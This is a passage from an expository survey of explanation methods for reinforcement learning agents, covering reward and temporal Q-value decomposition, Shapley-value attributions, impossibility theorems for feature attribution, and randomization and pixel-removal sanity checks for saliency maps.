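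*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) needs only recorded frames and the agent's action in each. It groups the frames by action and trains a generator to turn a frame from one group into a frame from another. A second network checks whether the result looks real and fits the intended group. The generator must also be able to turn the result back into the original frame, which discourages unnecessary changes. If the agent moves left in a frame of Space Invaders, the output might be the same frame with an enemy shot falling on the left, so that the agent would move right.

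Neither generator guarantees that the agent would act differently on the new frame. A tester can easily check this by giving the agent the frame, and if it does act differently, that is certain evidence about that one decision. It is harder to tell whether a smaller change would have been enough, or whether the game could ever produce the frame. The generator may also change things that often accompany the other action but don't affect the agent's choice. A tester can look for these by undoing the changes one at a time.

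Counterfactual images can also be used to explain classifiers, where they have the same weaknesses. For an agent, they also don't show what would happen after it took the different action.

### A causal model of the game

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) explain an action by its consequences. For the strategy game StarCraft II, they drew a graph of quantities such as supply depots, barracks and destroyed enemy units. Arrows labelled with actions show which quantities affect which others. Equations fitted to recorded play estimate the size of each effect. To explain why the agent builds a supply depot, a program follows the arrows from that action to the goal. It might answer that more depots support a larger army, which can destroy more enemy units. To answer "why not build barracks?", it compares this chain with the one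 that starts from building barracks.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, point out that a person has to build this model by hand. A more basic limit is that the graph describes the game, not the agent's network. The explanation would be the same even if the network built a depot whenever a certain pattern appeared on the screen. Researchers can test the equations by comparing their predictions with new games, but this would not show that the network uses the same chain of causes. An image classifier has no similar chain of effects to explain, because its label doesn't change the photograph.

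### Splitting a Q-value by type of reward

Reward decomposition also explains actions by their consequences, but it uses the agent's own estimates of those consequences. Many reward functions are sums of several terms, such as a reward for progress and penalties for using fuel and crashing. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues train a separate Q-function for each term. The agent adds up their values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

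The delivery robot's Q-values of 90 for left and 88 for right might break down like this:

| | Deliveries | Energy | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 100 | −4 | −6 | 90 |
| Right | 94 | −5 | −1 | 88 |
| Difference | +6 | +1 | −5 | +2 |

The robot goes left for the sake of deliveries, despite a higher risk of collision. With many reward types the table gets long, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation. It starts with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the delivery advantage of 6 outweighs the total disadvantage of 5, so the explanation leaves out energy. It then adds the disadvantages that made those advantages necessary, in this case collisions.

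The training method determines whether the separate numbers mean anything. An older algorithm, HRA, updates each Q-function as if the agent's later actions would serve that reward type alone. In Cliffworld, a small grid with gold, treasure, monsters and cliffs, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. Stepping up to the treasure would have ended the episode. Walking into the wall kept the episode going, so the gold estimate still counted the gold and the treasure estimate still counted the treasure. The total was therefore higher for walking into the wall, although the agent went for neither.

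Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by first finding the action a⁺ with the highest total in the next state s′. They then move the Q-function of every reward type c towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

so that all the estimates describe the same future behaviour. They prove that the estimates become correct for agents that store every value in a table. There is no such proof for neural networks. Cliffworld is small enough to calculate the exact values, and there the estimates of a simple network came very close to them, while HRA's were far off.

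In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a rocket, the breakdown revealed a problem with the reward function. Near the landing pad, the choice between firing the main engine and doing nothing depended almost entirely on the rewards for speed and distance, which designers had added to help the agent learn. The crash penalty, which was supposed to matter most, had little effect. The HRA agent also gave large positive estimates for some penalties, although a sum of negative rewards cannot be positive. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights.

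The parts add up to the number that determines the agent's action, so they account for its preference exactly. But each part is still a prediction, and has to be tested against the rewards the agent later collects. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues) extends the idea to actor-critic agents. The guarantee is weaker there, because the parts add up to the critic's estimate while the actor chooses the action. Ordinary classifiers have no counterpart to this method, because their scores don't predict future rewards.

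### Splitting a Q-value by time

Towers and colleagues split the Q-value by when the reward will arrive. In one of their examples, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount of 0.95 per step, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. These numbers look similar, but the lists of discounted rewards behind them do not:

- Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
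- Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

The drone prefers the coins because they come sooner. For a longer task, the network predicts the next N rewards and puts everything later into one final number:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁] + γE[r₂] + … + γᴺ⁻¹E[r_N] + (all later rewards)

E stands for the expected value, or average. The equation holds because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the rewards depend on one another.

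Towers and colleagues train the network using the fact that a reward five steps away will be four steps away at the next step. They move each prediction towards the discounted prediction made from the next state for a reward one step closer. Training only the total did not work, because many different lists of rewards have the same total.

They applied this to existing Atari agents by training a new network partly to imitate the old one. In one set of runs, the new agents scored slightly higher than the originals, for example 399 against 387 in Breakout. The explanation therefore describes the new agent, and the original may have worked differently.

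For one frame of Space Invaders, the network predicted a reward about every eight or nine steps. The first two predictions were sharp, at 6 and 15 steps ahead, while later ones spread over several steps. Because training capped rewards at 1, Towers and colleagues could read each predicted reward as the probability of hitting an alien at that step. In Seaquest, they compared firing with waiting. The network predicted an earlier reward for firing, but its predictions for the two actions were the same after that, so a wrong choice would only have delayed the reward briefly.

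The method also makes heatmaps more specific by separating rewards expected at different times, which an ordinary heatmap of the Q-value mixes together. In Breakout, a map for the reward one step ahead was brightest on the ball, while a map for the reward 40 steps ahead put more weight on the bricks.

As with reward types, the list always adds up to the agent's Q-value, but the individual numbers may be wrong. A network that predicts every reward three steps too late could still have nearly the right total. Towers and colleagues found that the totals were close to those of the original agents. Testing the timing would mean running the agent many times from the same state and recording when rewards arrive. A classifier makes its prediction in one step, so this method has no counterpart for classifiers either.

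A list of expected rewards still doesn't show what will happen on the screen. Dataset-similarity videos, another method from Towers's group, show what happened after a similar situation in the training recordings. The events in the clip are real, but they may not match what the agent will do next. The similarity measure may choose a misleading clip, since two frames of Pong can look nearly identical while the ball is moving in opposite directions. The agent may also act differently now, because the recording may date from before it had learned the game. With a simulator, a tester can check for both problems by letting the agent continue from the current state and comparing the result with the clip. People also explain classifiers by showing similar training images, but those images don't come with later frames that show what happened next.

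## What mathematics says about attributions

No record exists of how much each part of a frame really mattered, so a tester cannot check an attribution the way they can compare a clip with the recording it came from. One alternative is to state conditions that a fair attribution should meet and prove what follows from them. The best-known conditions come from game theory.

### Dividing a return among features

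In 1953, Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn something together should divide it. For an agent, the players are usually the features of its state, though they could also be the phases of a robot's task, and the thing to divide might be the return. Suppose an agent has to carry a key to a door, and its state has two features, its position and whether it holds the key. Let v(C) be its average return when it sees only the features in the set C:

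| Visible features | Average return |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| position | 0.6 |
| key | 0.2 |
| both | 1.0 |

Position adds 0.6 if the agent sees nothing else, but 0.8 if it already sees the key. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders, so position gets 0.7. The key adds 0.2 on its own and 0.4 after position, so it gets 0.3.

With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

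φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every set C of features that leaves out i, and |C| is the size of C. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in C come before i.

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- **Linearity:** if the return is the sum of two kinds of reward, a feature's share of the total is the sum of its shares of each.
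- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set get the same share.
- **Nullity:** a feature that never adds anything gets 0.

Nullity does not follow from efficiency, linearity and symmetry, although Beechey and colleagues describe it as a consequence of them. Giving every feature an equal share satisfies those three axioms but credits features that have no effect.

### What it means to hide a feature

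The formula needs a value, v, for every set of visible features, but a network has no output for a missing input. Sarpong and Commey call the definition of v often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. SHAP, a popular software package for applying Shapley values to model predictions, replaces hidden features with values from other data and averages the outputs. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that SHAP treats the features as independent. The alternative is to average only over cases that match the visible features.

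These two definitions can give different answers about which inputs a model uses. For example, a cart might steer by its satellite position and ignore its wheel counter, even though the two readings always agree. SHAP's approach gives the wheel counter no credit, while averaging over matching cases gives it half, because the counter's reading is enough to work out the satellite position.

The first result is more faithful to the cart's network, but to get it, SHAP has to combine a satellite position at one end of the warehouse with a counter reading from the other. The cart is never in such a state, so its behaviour there may be meaningless. Beechey and colleagues therefore mainly average over matching states, so their values measure what a feature reveals about the agent's behaviour, whether or not the network uses that feature.

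### Three games for one agent

Before 2023, researchers had applied SHAP directly to agents' policies and value functions. Beechey and colleagues use a gridworld with four squares in two rows to show what the Shapley values of a value function miss. Every move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal, to the north, adds 10. Moving north is always the best action, and the return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top. The features are the coordinates x and y.

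In the bottom-left square, the Q-value of north is 8. With no coordinates visible, the average over the four squares is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers this to 8, whether or not x is already visible, so y gets an attribution of −0.5 and x gets 0. But neither coordinate affects how well the agent does, because it would go north and get a return of 8 whatever it saw.

They conclude that Shapley values of a value function explain a predictor, while those of a policy explain decisions. Neither explains performance, which is the return that the agent collects. In their later framework, Beechey and colleagues use the same formula for three games, each with its own v(C) for a state s:

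- **Behaviour:** the average probability of an action, over the states the agent visits that match s on the features in C.
- **Prediction:** the average estimated state-value over those same states.
- **Outcome:** the expected return from s if the agent sees only the features in C whenever it is in s, and everything elsewhere. In s, it chooses actions with the average probabilities from the behaviour game.

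In the gridworld, only the prediction game gives y any credit. In another of their gridworlds, contributions to behaviour differ from contributions to outcome. In one square, x raises the probability of the best action more than y does, but the two contribute equally to the return because x also makes the worst action more likely.

All three games disagree about a car that follows road signs. Each sign shows an arrow and a distance. At the first junction the sign points right and shows 10 miles, but a left turn would be just as short. At the second it points left and shows 2 miles, and a right turn would take the car off the map and end the run. The rewards are the same as in the gridworld. The arrow and the distance get equal credit:

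| Junction | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, seeing either feature raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1. The return is 8 whichever way the car turns, so neither feature gets credit for the outcome. The predicted return falls from 8.5 to 8 because the sign shows that the car still has two turns to make. At the second junction, guessing would give an average return of 4 instead of 9, so both features matter to the outcome.

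The equal credit depends on averaging over matching states. Beechey and colleagues also consider a car that follows the arrow when the arrow is visible and guesses otherwise. For that car, the arrow gets the full 0.5 for behaviour and the distance gets nothing. Both cars take the same route when they see the whole sign, so watching them drive would not show which explanation is right.

The outcome game can also give negative credit. In a taxi game from the 2023 paper, the passenger's destination has a negative value before pickup. A taxi that could see the destination but not the passenger would be more likely to drive to the destination too early. The real taxi always sees both and never makes this mistake. The negative value comes from imagined taxis with part of their view missing, so it doesn't mean that hiding the destination would improve the real one.

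### Computing the values

The number of sets of features doubles with every added feature. Beechey and colleagues calculated exact values for a 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper, which has 16 features, 65,536 sets and about 175,000 states. They describe this as close to the limit for exact calculation. In two successive positions, the same square got the most credit for both behaviour and outcome. The agent opened this square in the first position, and the number it revealed was the only clue that settled where the second mine was.

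For larger problems, Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to estimate the values. To explain behaviour, their method, FastSVERL, works in two stages:

1. One network receives a state with some features replaced by a value that never occurs, and tries to reproduce the agent's action probabilities. Several states look the same after this replacement, so the best it can do is learn their average, which is v(C).
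2. Another network outputs a Shapley value for every feature. Training adjusts it so that, over many different sets C, the values of the features in C add up as closely as possible to v(C) − v(no features). They usually can't match every set exactly, but Beechey and Şimşek weight the sets so that the best overall fit gives the Shapley values, once a final correction has made the values of all the features add up to the right total.

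The outcome game is harder because hiding features in one state changes what happens afterwards. Calculating each v(C) separately would mean solving a new reinforcement learning problem for every combination of state and feature set. FastSVERL instead trains one extra network that takes the state and the feature set as inputs and estimates the return.

In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, Beechey and Şimşek could compare the estimates with exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 at every stage, although errors in one network made the next less accurate. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which is large compared with a value such as 0.25, so an error below 0.01 does not guarantee that the features are ranked correctly.

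They also explained behaviour in versions with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training took about as many updates with 36 features as with 24. Nobody could calculate the exact values for these games, so the result shows that training converges at this scale, but not that the explanations are accurate. A variant skips the first network and replaces v(C) with the agent's action probabilities in one randomly chosen matching state. It halved the training time in the small game and was as accurate as training with exact averages.

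FastSVERL requires information about which states the agent tends to visit. Beechey and Şimşek say continuous state spaces are a challenge because stored experience covers them only sparsely. Camera images would be difficult for the same reason, although people use heatmaps most often on such images.

### Why adding up is not enough

A fair division of credit may still not tell anyone what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for many widely used methods it need not. Besides SHAP, their result covers Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line from a baseline x′, often a black image, to the actual input x. It averages the gradient along the line and multiplies it by the change in each feature:

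IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here f is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline input, or minus its average output over the baselines if there are several. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

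The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models includes, for any behaviour near the input, models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models. Finally, the theorem assumes that at least some of the baseline lies outside the region of interest.

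A small example shows the idea of the proof. A loan model's score depends only on income, and this applicant's income is 50 (in thousands). The baseline is an income of 0. The applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help.

1. Take one model whose score rises from −1 to 1 between incomes of 45 and 55, and another whose score falls from 1 to −1. Both give a score of 0 at 50.
2. Outside this range, the models can do anything. Let both have a score of −3 at income 0 and follow a straight line from there to their value at 45.
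3. Completeness now fixes the attribution. Income gets 0 − (−3) = 3 in both models. Linearity ensures that this stays the same if the models also receive other features and ignore them.
4. The attribution is the same, so any rule that uses only the attribution has to give the same answer for both models, and is wrong about one of them.

A randomized rule does no better. If it outputs "rising" with probability p, it is right about the rising model with probability p and about the falling one with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they do for someone who guesses without looking at the model. Changing the score at income 0 to −8 would raise both attributions to 8 without affecting anything the applicant asked about.

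This result describes the worst case, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied a family of simple curves chosen at random, and found that the sign of a complete and linear attribution gave the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the datasets with a few named features, but on images every method was close to chance.

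The image result covers only questions about single pixels, while people usually read heatmaps by region. The theorem, though, extends to groups of features.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what question the explanation should answer and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a watermark affects a diagnosis, a tester can change the watermark at random many times and see whether the output moves by more than a chosen amount. If the output can't change too abruptly, enough queries will almost certainly reveal any such effect. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of the sensitive models with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

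Plain gradients also reliably show how the output responds to a sufficiently small change. Occlusion correctly measures the effect of a particular replacement, such as the change of 3 in both scores when the income in the loan example is replaced with 0, but this doesn't show whether a small raise would help.

### Which results hold for agents

Shapley's theorem holds for any v, so it applies to all three of the games for agents, but it does not help choose between them. Linearity also applies unchanged to rewards. For example, the delivery robot's battery gauge gets a share of the delivery reward and a share of the energy cost, and these add up to its share of the total.

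Linearity is less straightforward for policies. Beechey and colleagues apply it to an agent that picks one of two policies at random at every step. This agent visits different states from one that follows either policy throughout, which changes the averages over visited states. The credits under the two policies would combine as the axiom requires only if the averages used a fixed set of states.

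Bilodeau and colleagues tested no agents, but their proof does not depend on the output being a class label. A trained agent's Q-value is also a fixed function of the frame, so the theorem applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients maps of Q-values if the baseline is a black frame or a fixed set of recordings. In that case, a positive score for the ball's speed does not show that a faster ball would raise the Q-value.

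The proof does not directly apply to averages over the states an agent visits. It requires changing the policy in distant states, which would change where the agent goes and therefore the baseline. Averaging over matching states also breaks linearity in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense, because it assigns credit to features the model does not use, such as the cart's wheel counter.

The outcome game needs its own theorem because the return depends on the environment as well as the network. A flexible network therefore does not guarantee a flexible relationship between a feature and the return. For example, both routes from the car's first junction are equally long, so changing the choice of turn there could not change the return.

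Gradients become less useful too. If an agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, a small enough change to one frame usually leaves its action the same. The gradient of the return is then 0, even if a slightly larger change would make the agent crash.

Direct queries still work, but they take far more computation. One forward pass of the network gives a Q-value, while estimating a return requires playing to the end of the episode, often many times because outcomes vary by chance. With 100 runs of 1,000 steps for each query, 20,000 queries would take two billion steps. Hiding a feature in every state, as the 2023 paper also proposes, measures something different again, because the agent then has to act without that feature for the whole run.

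### Rankings that change after retraining

In their preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim a different limit on attributions, which concerns models retrained from a new random start. They argue that when features are collinear (strongly correlated), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it has no ties. Completeness here is unrelated to the SHAP property of the same name.

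The central assumption is that for any two correlated features, some good models rely more on one and others rely more on the other. One cart might rely more on its satellite position and another on its wheel counter, with both driving equally well. A single ranking for both carts has to put one feature first, so it is wrong about one of them.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption. Caraker and colleagues have checked the derivation with proof software, but this check can't show how often real models meet the assumption. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, but they used supervised models, not reinforcement learning agents. They also wrongly describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that no attribution method can have both completeness and linearity, although SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

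This limit matters less for explaining one particular agent than the title suggests. A ranking can be faithful to that agent and still differ from the ranking for a retrained version, because the two agents rely on different features. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties. For the carts, this would show that agents trained this way rely on both sensors about equally on average, but an engineer would have to examine a particular cart to learn which sensor failure would make it crash.

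## Randomizing the network and removing pixels

A proof can show what an attribution method fails to guarantee, but not how well the method works on a particular trained network. Researchers mostly test this with randomization tests and removal tests, both developed on image classifiers.

### Replacing the learned weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a photograph. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the outlines. An edge detector never runs the classifier, so its output can't explain what the classifier does, but nobody could tell this from the pictures.

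They proposed a test that doesn't rely on how a map looks:

1. Draw a map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and draw the map for the same image again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until none of the learned weights are left.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Randomizing the weights makes the network's outputs meaningless, so a map that depends on what the network learned should change a lot. Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in three ways. Spearman rank correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels, and is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The third measure is the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOGs), which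 record edge directions in each small part of a map.

Plain gradient maps changed as they should, and so did the maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer to draw a coarse heatmap. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. It computes the gradient as usual but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network's activation functions, which makes the maps look cleaner. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, failed in the same way. The methods that failed had done well on other metrics, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024).

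The results for Integrated Gradients, and for a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input, depended on the measure. The rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, the correlation stayed high, and the bird in one photograph was still recognisable in the map after they randomized several blocks of layers. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so in a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0 and get a score of 0 whatever the weights are. Even a random network therefore produces a map in the shape of the digit.

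In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the data instead. They trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of those labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. This test has no direct counterpart for agents, which have no labels to shuffle. A researcher could train an agent on meaningless rewards, but that would also change which states the agent visits and therefore its training data.

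### Why some maps ignore the last layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran the weight test on eight methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For all except DeepLIFT, the maps barely depended on the later layers. For one photograph, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

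The cause is easiest to see with the LRP rule that ignores negative contributions. Passing relevance down one layer with this rule means multiplying it by a matrix that has no negative entries. Suppose every layer has two neurons and passes 60% of each neuron's relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other one. The explanation for "cat" starts with all the relevance on one neuron, and the explanation for "dog" starts with all of it on the other:

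| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

The difference shrinks to a fifth of its size at every layer. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The starting vector can then change only the scale of the map, which people normalise away before drawing the map. So the output layer, which determines whether the network answers "cat" or "dog", has almost no influence on the map.

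Negative entries can prevent this convergence. If each neuron passed 150% of its relevance straight down and −50% to the other neuron, the difference between the two explanations would double at every layer. In real networks, a few negative entries are not enough. The LRP rule that doubles the positive shares and subtracts the negative ones still converged, and settings extreme enough to avoid convergence gave noisy maps. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, avoids convergence by letting positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

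Beylier and colleagues used both of these LRP rules on agents, so their maps may reveal little about what an agent's output layer does. This affects their main conclusions less, because an object's share of the relevance can change with the lower layers alone, and the main patterns in Atari and Pong did not depend on LRP. Networks that play Atari also tend to have about five layers, against 16 in one of the classifiers that Sixt and colleagues tested, so differences between actions have fewer layers over which to shrink. But before using such a map to explain why an agent went left instead of right, researchers should check that the maps for the two actions differ.

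*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets the failures differently. It argues that these maps show the input information the network uses in its decision, rather than how much each pixel mattered. That could explain why researchers have been able to use them to find networks that rely on accidental features of their training images. Even so, a map that is the same for "cat" and "dog" can't explain why the network chose one over the other.

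### Objections to the weight test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the test because of the images used. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights it, and the map for a random network may too. The two maps are then similar even if the method works perfectly. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for training classifiers, also show a single object in the centre.

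They therefore designed tasks in which they knew that the two maps should differ. In one task, half of the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to recognise which ones. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the one from a particular group of classes. Guided backpropagation did as well as plain gradients on these tasks. Its maps changed when a random network replaced the trained one, and they highlighted the correct object in the two-object images.

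These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They don't show that it depends on the output layer, because Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that differed in every layer. Lower layers trained to find espressos respond to different parts of an image than random layers do, and this alone could change the map. The layer-by-layer results of Adebayo and colleagues are therefore still a problem for anyone who wants to explain a choice between two labels. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use a method that is independent of the model, but they worry that too many methods pass a careful version of the test for it to help much in choosing between them.

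Binder and colleagues make two other objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). First, maps of pure noise pass easily, since no two noise maps look alike. Second, randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. Strongly active neurons in those layers stay strongly active and probably still contribute a lot to the now random output. A faithful map of the partly randomized network should therefore look somewhat like the original map, but the test penalises that similarity. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use the test to rank methods.

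In *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test with two new versions. The first averages each map over several noisy copies of the image before comparing, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The second randomizes the whole network at once and measures whether the map becomes more complex, on the grounds that a random network should give a less orderly explanation. This version needs no similarity measure, but it assumes that complexity is a good sign of lost learning.

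Researchers still use the original test, sometimes to draw conclusions it can't support. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of image classifier, found low similarity between the maps before and after randomization, and took this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. Low similarity shows that the maps change when the weights do, but not that the maps are right, since random noise would give the same result.

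### Randomizing an agent's network

Huber and colleagues applied the weight test to agents. As far as they knew, nobody had tried it on a range of perturbation methods for any kind of model. They trained deep Q-networks on four Atari games. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders well, but Frostbite and Pac-Man badly. They then tested occlusion, RISE, LIME, SARFA and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues on 1,000 states from each game. Randomizing a layer can reverse a map's signs, so they compared both the new map and its sign-reversed version with the original and kept the higher similarity.

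Most of the methods depended on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient methods do for classifiers. LIME did badly on one of the three measures, HOG correlation, but this was probably an artefact, because all LIME maps of a frame use the same superpixels and so have edges in the same places whatever the weights are.

The blur method was the main exception. Its maps barely changed when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer computes the Q-values the agent uses to choose its actions. Huber and colleagues tried two modifications to find out why. Blacking out the circles instead of blurring them made hardly any difference. The other modification changed the formula, which adds up the squared changes in all the outputs. When they used only the change in the chosen action's Q-value instead, the maps depended much more on the output layer.

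A small example suggests why the formula matters so much. Suppose blurring one spot changes two neurons in the last hidden layer by 3 and 4, while blurring another changes them by 5 and 0. If action 1 depends only on the first neuron and action 2 only on the second, the squared changes over both actions add up to 25 for each spot. Rotating the output weights leaves both totals at 25. With many actions, random weights act almost like a rotation, so the map mostly shows how strongly each spot affects the hidden layer. But the change for a single action depends on the weights. Here the two spots change action 1 by 3 and 5 and action 2 by 4 and 0, and new weights would give other numbers.

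Huber and colleagues call this the first computational evidence for the objection Puri and colleagues raised when they proposed SARFA, that the blur method mixes all the actions together. The maps of Greydanus and colleagues may well show which parts of the frame the network processes, but they are weak evidence about why it picked a particular action.

Yona and Greenfeld's objection probably also applies to Atari games. Many of them show a few bright objects on a black background, much like handwritten digits, so the maps of a trained agent and a random one may look similar simply because both highlight the objects.

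### Removing what the map ranks highest

A method can pass the weight test and still rank the pixels wrongly. To check the ranking, researchers remove pixels in order of claimed importance, starting with the highest, and plot the model's output after each step as a deletion curve. If the map is right, the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. For an insertion curve, they start from an image with none of its original pixels and restore the most important ones first. The output should then rise quickly, so a large area is good.

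For example, suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for an image with four patches. Removing the patches in the order given by one map lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Removing them in the order given by a second map lowers it to 0.85, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The areas under the two curves are about 0.28 and 0.61, so the first map does better.

The two curves can disagree because deletion tests which pixels the model needs, while insertion tests which pixels are enough for it. If a game shows the number of lives in two corners, deleting one of the counters removes no information, but inserting one into an empty frame is enough to show the number of lives.

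Researchers score explanations of text in the same way. In *ERASER* (2019), a collection of seven language datasets for testing explanations, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues define two scores for the words r that an explanation selects from a text x. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

- **Comprehensiveness:** p(x) − p(x without r), which should be high.
- **Sufficiency:** p(x) − p(r alone), which should be low.

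Suppose a model is 90% sure that the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" is positive. If its confidence falls to 40% without "superb", that word's comprehensiveness is 0.5. If the word alone gives 85%, its sufficiency is 0.05. For methods that score every word, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues average each measure over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top half. The datasets also mark the words that people considered important, but agreement with those words measures plausibility.

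Removal scores are not very reliable. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues examined them in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020) with methods that psychologists use to check questionnaires. They found that researchers calculated the scores in inconsistent ways, and that apparently minor choices, such as what to put in place of the removed pixels, had a large effect on the results. The scores were also inconsistent from one image to the next, so one method could beat another on average but do worse on a large share of the images. Huber and colleagues report that Tomsett and colleagues advise using several versions of the test and looking for the reasons when their results differ.

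### Inputs that the model never saw in training

Part of this instability comes from the altered inputs. A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data. When the output changes, the model may have lost information it relied on, or it may be responding to the black shapes. Deleting words from a sentence causes the same problem, because the remaining words often don't form a sentence.

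Sarpong and Commey trace implausible explanations to inputs of this kind, and say that occlusion, SHAP and LIME use them. A test can therefore have the same fault as the method it evaluates, and the two may agree for that reason. For example, a map made by blacking out patches has an advantage when the test also blacks out pixels. Huber and colleagues left out the deletion test because it was too similar to the way perturbation methods create their maps.

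Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) addressed the problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by retraining. Their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest with an average colour in every training and test image. It then trains a network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because this network was trained on images with those pixels removed, a fall in accuracy means that the pixels must have contained information useful for classification. By this standard, many popular methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, were no better than a random choice of pixels. Only certain methods that combine the gradients for many noisy copies of an image did better than random.

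However, retraining tests a new network instead of the one the attribution explains. For the cart that steers by its satellite position and ignores its wheel counter, a correct attribution ranks the satellite position first. But if an engineer removes that input and trains a new cart, the new cart will steer by the wheel counter and drive just as well, so the correct attribution will get a bad score. The retrained network can also use the pattern of missing pixels. If a map marks exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a grey patch in the shape of a bird, which the network can learn to recognize.

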